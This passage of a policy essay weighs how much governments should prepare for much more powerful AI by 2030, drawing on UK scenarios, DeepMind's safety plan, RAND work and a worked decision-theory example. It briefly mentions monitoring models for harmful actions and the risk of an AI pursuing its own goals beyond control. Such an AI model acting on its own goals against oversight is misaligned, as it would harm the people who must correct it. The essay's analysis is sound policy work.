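At first glance the UK office seems to have lowered its expectations:

| 2023 scenario | Capability score | 2026 successor | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |
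| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | 5 |
| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3 |

The scale has changed since 2023, when a score of 1 meant AI that answered prompts under supervision. In 2026 the same score means AI that automates many digital tasks and, in the narratives, writes nearly all code. The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the most advanced abilities took longer to arrive.

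The office also revised its view of what kind of AI would put people out of work. In the first set of scenarios, narrow systems designed for particular industries disrupted the workforce, while in the second, general-purpose AI does most of what remote workers do. The office had once reported that many experts were sceptical about AGI arriving soon, but by 2026 it expected AI of roughly human level in certain strategically important fields within the next few years.

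In the first report, the office wrote that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely. The second report's main findings include serious, "potentially even existential" harms if governments do not intervene. The security score of the scenario with the most advanced AI fell from 4 in "Knife's Edge" to 1 in "Take-Off", partly because "Take-Off" absorbed the other high-capability scenario. The 2026 set is more hopeful in one respect, because the office added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

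The Department of Health and Social Care went further than the office when it adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It took highly capable AI as given and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It reasoned that the health service needs to decide how to use and govern advanced AI regardless of exactly when it arrives. But a hospital budget that counts on savings from AI would be most at risk in "Slow Burn", one of the two scenarios the department left out.

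## Deciding how much to prepare for much more powerful AI

Ministers can test a policy against every scenario, but they have to pass one budget and one set of laws. They have to do so while forecasters disagree, because some of the disagreement will last until the outcome is known. Several research groups argue that governments should therefore treat AI much more powerful than today's as feasible by 2030 and start preparing for it, without assuming it will come.

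### The argument and its premises

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a version of this argument about AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They leave it to others to show that such AI could arrive within ten years. Applied to 2030, the argument has four premises:

1. No known limit rules out AI far more capable than today's by 2030.
2. Informed forecasters give such AI a substantial probability.
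3. Its consequences would be large.
4. Some preparation takes years, so it has to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) finds no principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the best people. In some narrow fields it has already gone well past them. The best chess program of 2024 had a rating of 3643, compared with a human record of 2882, which implies an expected score of about 99% against the strongest player in history. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about work that depends on judgement. The paper also comes from Google DeepMind, which is trying to build such AI. But the premise only requires that nobody knows of a barrier, and the supplies of chips and power seem to leave room for several more years of growth.

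Forecasters disagree more about the probability. Experts on the LEAP panel gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance on average. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Shah and colleagues also cite a much lower 2021 estimate of an 8% chance by 2036, which was based on broad comparisons with other cases and deliberately not on how AI works.

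The record of past AI predictions is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of much more powerful AI by 2030 close to zero. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts and made predictions much like earlier ones that had failed.

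More powerful AI could have large consequences even if firms adopt it slowly. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect economic change to take decades, make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital before the hospital has reorganised its own work around AI.

Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. If that takes three years, a government that begins in January 2027 will be ready in January 2030, while one that first waits two years for better evidence will be ready in January 2032.

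Preparing for much more powerful AI can be worth it even if such AI is unlikely. But preparation costs money whether or not anyone needs it, so the probability has to be more than negligible. How high it has to be depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### How Google DeepMind plans around 2030

Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They counted AI as powerful if it was at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They gave no probability, and their plan does not depend on one.

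Because time might be short, they wanted a safety plan that a developer could put into effect at any point. They concentrated on measures that fit present training methods, such as using AI to help people check other AI's work and monitoring models for harmful actions. They left out theoretical research that might give stronger guarantees but could take many years. They called the problem an "evidence dilemma" because developers have to prepare for the most severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

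One approach is to assume that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in compute or research effort. A developer can then plan for the next few increases in scale and put off the special problems of superintelligence, instead of trying to prepare for everything.

If AI progress stalled, much of this research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger it addresses would disappear too. The plan depends more on what kind of AI arrives than on when it arrives. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to rethink much of it if a new kind of AI replaced today's.

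### RAND's comparison with defence planning

Sarma and colleagues at RAND compared AI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, such as a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Planners may disagree about how likely these are, but they work out responses anyway. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. The researchers want agencies to add AI scenarios, including some in which AI advances very quickly.

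The comparison has limits. Armed forces already have staff, money and regular exercises for a war they hope to avoid, and they can study earlier wars. A government preparing for advanced AI often starts with few experts and has no earlier case to learn from. Starting early is therefore more valuable, but early mistakes are also more likely.

Sarma and colleagues then consider the common claim that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If a government builds up technical expertise and testing in the 2020s and transformative AI does not arrive until 2050, it has spent money early on things that are useful anyway. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government has done nothing, developers may release systems with dangerous abilities and no safeguards.

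They give even more space to the case against too much precaution. Planners tend to give too little weight to the harm it causes, because that harm is spread thinly, appears late and includes inventions that people never attempted, which nobody can count. The claim that a catastrophe is possible can also justify almost any amount of spending, since someone can use it to defend each new measure.

One approach is to sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worthwhile whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as developing the ability to test AI systems and creating forums for international coordination. Support for research and training should also continue regardless of the forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. Strict safety rules in the near term, however, make sense only if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to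 jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Officials should state their assumptions about timing openly so that they can revisit them.

Security policy has to respond as soon as a dangerous ability exists, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. For security, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses or falling wages, but only if the government has already built the system that delivers it. Expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation. Even a system built in advance may not be enough if AI displaces people very quickly, because retraining helps little when there are no comparable jobs.

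### Three levels of preparation

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the standard ways to choose when the future is unknown. The two economists doubt that current methods are leading to superintelligence, but the same rules apply to a government that has to decide how seriously to take the possibility. The planner first discards any option that another option at least matches in every future and beats in some. Several rules exist for choosing among the rest:

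- Expected loss: weight the loss in each future by its probability, and choose the option with the lowest average.
- Worst case: choose the option whose largest loss is smallest.
- Minimax regret: work out how much worse each option does in each future than the best option for that future. This difference is the regret. Choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

Only the first rule needs probabilities. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory does not single out any of the three rules as the most intelligent.

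Suppose a government is considering three programmes. Light preparation is a small team that follows developments. Moderate preparation adds a testing agency, stronger cyber defences and draft emergency powers. Heavy preparation also includes licences for all powerful models and large reserve funds. The losses below are invented figures in billions of pounds and include the cost of each programme. The expected loss assumes a 40% chance of slow progress, a 40% chance of continued progress and a 20% chance of acceleration.

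| Preparation | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 10 | 100 | 24 | 70 |
| Moderate | 5 | 8 | 50 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Heavy | 25 | 25 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Light preparation's regret is greatest if AI progress accelerates, when it loses 100 and heavy preparation would have lost only 30. Heavy preparation's regret is greatest if progress is slow, when the government spends 25 on something it didn't need. Moderate preparation has both the lowest expected loss and the smallest maximum regret. Heavy preparation is best under the worst-case rule, because its largest loss is only 30.

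The choice changes with the probability of acceleration, *p*. If slow and continued progress stay equally likely, moderate preparation costs 1.5 more than light preparation on average when AI does not accelerate, and saves 50 when it does. The two are equally good when

50 × *p* = 1.5 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1.5 / 51.5, or about 3%. Heavy preparation costs 18.5 more than moderate preparation without acceleration and saves 20 with it, so it becomes the best choice only when *p* exceeds 18.5 / 38.5, or 48%. Anywhere between 3% and 48%, moderate preparation has the lowest expected loss. A minister who thinks acceleration 10% likely and one who thinks it 40% likely should therefore choose the same programme.

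That wide range depends on the preparation working. If moderate preparation reduced the loss under acceleration from 100 to only 90, instead of 50, it would be the best choice only if the probability of acceleration were between 13% and 24%. How much a measure would help matters as much as how likely acceleration is, but it gets less public debate, and there is often less evidence about it. Mowshowitz, for example, has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If no such plan exists, spending more on preparation for that date would achieve little, and a delay would be worth more.

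The choice also depends on which futures the planner includes. Britain's health department left the slow scenarios out of its planning. Without the slow column in the example, the greatest regret for heavy preparation falls to 17, and it replaces moderate preparation as the minimax regret choice. Without the accelerated column, the choice is light preparation. Dominitz and Manski warn against excluding futures without good evidence and against including so many that one ignores what is known.

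Climate researchers have used minimax regret on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from published literature, derived candidate policies from them and looked for the policy whose worst-case regret was smallest. It averaged over uncertain quantities within each model but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves. Nobody has a comparable collection of models for AI, so a planner who uses minimax regret has to rely on a handful of scenarios chosen by judgement.

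### What it costs to expect too much

Legislators who expect a technology to develop in a particular way may regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers almost immediately made mostly obsolete. Rules like this are hard to remove and can do great harm while they last. Winter and Bullock blame regulation for the high cost of nuclear power, and think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

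Rules for AI could have similar drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that large companies can afford to comply with complicated requirements, but start-ups often can't. Badly written rules could also stop people from using today's AI to defend their computer systems.

Preparing for much more powerful AI also costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments spend too little on preventing pandemics, and they would welcome it if worries about AI led to more spending. But they object to treating bioterrorism as an AI problem, because most of the useful defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, work whether or not the attacker used AI. A government that spent the same money on measures aimed only at AI would get less protection.

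Fear of powerful AI can also concentrate power. If only a few companies may build the best models, they face less competition, and only their own researchers can study those models closely. A flaw in one widely used model would also affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

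A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore said his prediction about chips became more or less self-fulfilling because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. Similarly, a government that expects a rival to have AGI by 2028 may fund its own companies and skip safety tests to get there first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

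### What it costs to expect too little

The most obvious danger of underestimating AI is running out of time to prepare. Winter and Bullock think a government caught unprepared would probably regulate anyway, hastily and too harshly, once people realised how much was about to change. Underestimating AI can therefore lead to bad rules, as overestimating it can.

Institutions have often been slow to believe in rapid growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. The industry instead kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that increases output more than ninefold in ten years.

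Plans can also fail together. If the departments for health, education and defence all assume slow progress and progress is fast, all their plans would fail at once, and all three would need the same few AI specialists and emergency money. The Government Office for Science wants its five scenarios to be a shared baseline across the British government. That would make departments' plans consistent, but any future missing from the set, such as one in which very capable AI spreads slowly, may be missing from every plan.

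Mowshowitz wrote in November that a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay manageable beyond 2027, or if it assumes the decisive events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

### Measures that help in either case

Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that they think would help however AI develops. They want to strengthen institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They also want governments to be better able to make good policy, by hiring technical experts and requiring developers to disclose more about high-stakes systems. Their other proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents.

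These proposals overlap heavily with those of people who expect much faster progress. Winter and Bullock also propose that governments gather information and build expertise before writing detailed rules. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) discusses the think tank IFP's proposals for monitoring and managing automated AI research. Clark compares such measures to giving a car more pedals and sensors, which make it easier to slow down or change direction in a crisis.

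The ability to check what AI companies claim would be useful to governments very soon. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a planning exercise in which an American company tells the government that it has reached AGI and asks for direct support. The participants emphasised that the government had to be able to understand frontier developments for itself. Part of this scenario happened a few months ago, when OpenAI's co-founder announced that AGI had arrived. A government without its own testers has little evidence beyond what the company says and how its competitors react.

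Such measures cost money, even though they are sometimes called "no regret", and many would not be ready if AI accelerated in 2027. For example, a testing agency that opens in 2030 could not help with the models of 2028. Sarma and colleagues accept that, on the shortest credible timelines, much more powerful AI would arrive before much of the preparation they recommend was finished. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly. Giving existing testers access to unreleased models, for instance, takes much less time than setting up a new agency.

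### Resilience or restriction

Other measures help in one future and do harm in another. Releasing a model so that anyone can download it spreads power more widely and gives defenders better tools, but if AI becomes superintelligent, such releases could make it impossible to control. Limiting powerful models to a few licensed companies could make superintelligent AI easier to control, but it concentrates power and leaves defenders with worse tools. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise between the two approaches is likely to work.

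They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity on the early internet, this meant paying people to report flaws, repairing software faster and testing it automatically. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences. RAND researchers also favour resilience and cite civil defence and preparations for terrorism after 2001 as models, with roles for firms and local authorities as well as national governments.

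Restricting AI relies on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions can keep a new ability from spreading widely for a few months at most. To maintain the restrictions, governments would have to control more and more of what people can build and publish, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat the whole system.

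They also explain why governments have done so little to improve resilience. Doing so requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Voters may also like to see the burden fall on the companies that create the risk.

The case for resilience is strongest where people misuse AI, because defenders can block the physical steps of an attack or repair its target. It is weaker against an AI that acts on its own goals, since the proposed resilience measures include some that would make such a system harder to control. The recommendation is to pursue those measures cautiously for now, while getting better at changing course. But a developer can't take back a model it has released for download, and although a government can repeal a licensing rule, Winter and Bullock would point out that it often doesn't. Resilience also takes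 time to build, so a short restriction can support it as well as compete with it. For example, a few months' delay could be valuable if hospitals used the time to repair their software.

### Triggers for reassessment

A government that starts with moderate preparation needs to know when to do more. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink any assumption of slow progress once they observe AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

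AI may already be close to both. One programmer would surely need far longer than a few weeks to write the prototype operating system that Fable 5.2's agents wrote, though whether it counts depends on how much it leaves out and how much people helped. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision.

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such indicators automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on one benchmark after another without any major change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. Similarly, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold for doubled progress months before the company said so. A trigger that requires ministers to review a policy within, say, 60 days would avoid part of the problem, because nobody would have to agree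 on the response in advance.

Google DeepMind's plan contains a less formal trigger. Shah and colleagues put off work on the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns during use, because they judged that AI was still poor at this kind of learning. They cited the ARC-AGI test of unfamiliar problems as a measure of the skill and said developers should keep monitoring it. GPT-6 Astra has since almost solved the first version of that test. Models still learn little from months of experience, so the risk may remain small, but one of the original reasons for postponing the work has largely gone.

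Reviews also have to be frequent. In April, Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which the best models were still well below expert level. By September, Astra had nearly solved both. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators continuously, as financial firms track markets, because annual assessments would come too late if AI advanced that quickly.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

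Winter and Bullock write that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation. In their view, a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worthwhile many times over if it had a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in human history. Critics object that this reasoning can justify anything. In the worked example, if every loss under acceleration were 100 times larger, heavy preparation would be the best choice at any probability of acceleration above about 1%.

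Winter and Bullock's calculation is weak because it leaves out the harm a failed programme could do. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing a £100 billion loss, giving an expected benefit of £5 billion. If it also has a 4% chance of causing a loss of the same size, for example by driving research to a country with fewer safeguards, the expected benefit falls to £1 billion and the programme only breaks even. Winter and Bullock use similar reasoning against banning AI, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic as well as cause a disaster. They exclude measures that would seriously slow innovation, but public programmes can backfire in other ways.

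Most of the forecasts are well above 3%, and the losses in the example are large but ordinary, so the argument for moderate preparation does not depend on tiny probabilities or unlimited losses. A planner can also compare an AI measure with other uses of the same money, such as pandemic prevention, by estimating how much harm each would prevent.

### Setting priorities without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have too little basis to guide policy. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Yet without probabilities it is hard to decide whether to spend the next £1 billion on AI testing or flood defences.

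A rough probability range is enough for many decisions. In the example, someone who can't say whether acceleration is 10% or 40% likely can still choose moderate preparation. But for expensive measures, no decision rule avoids the need to judge the probability more closely. A minister who wants to minimise expected losses and chooses heavy preparation is acting as if acceleration were at least 48% likely, even without naming a figure. Stating the figure is better because others can then challenge it.

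Sarma and colleagues add that a probability by itself is of limited use, because a minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how much later AI would gain an ability if governments restricted investment.

### Forecasts from interested parties

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Companies can present AGI as close enough to justify investment and light regulation now, but far enough away that nobody can check the promise. Google DeepMind, which made the statement about 2030, has this kind of commercial interest.

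This is a good reason to discount company forecasts, but it doesn't explain all of them. In 2011, long before the present investment boom, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His estimate in November 2026 was only moderately higher. METR took no payment for its findings at Anthropic, though it depended on the company for data. Companies can also have an interest in low forecasts, since one that wants to avoid regulation gains if officials believe its products will never be dangerous.

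A planner can adjust a forecast for bias. If company leaders put the chance of acceleration at 60% and the planner thinks they exaggerate threefold, the corrected figure is 20%. In the example, that makes moderate preparation the best choice, rather than heavy preparation.
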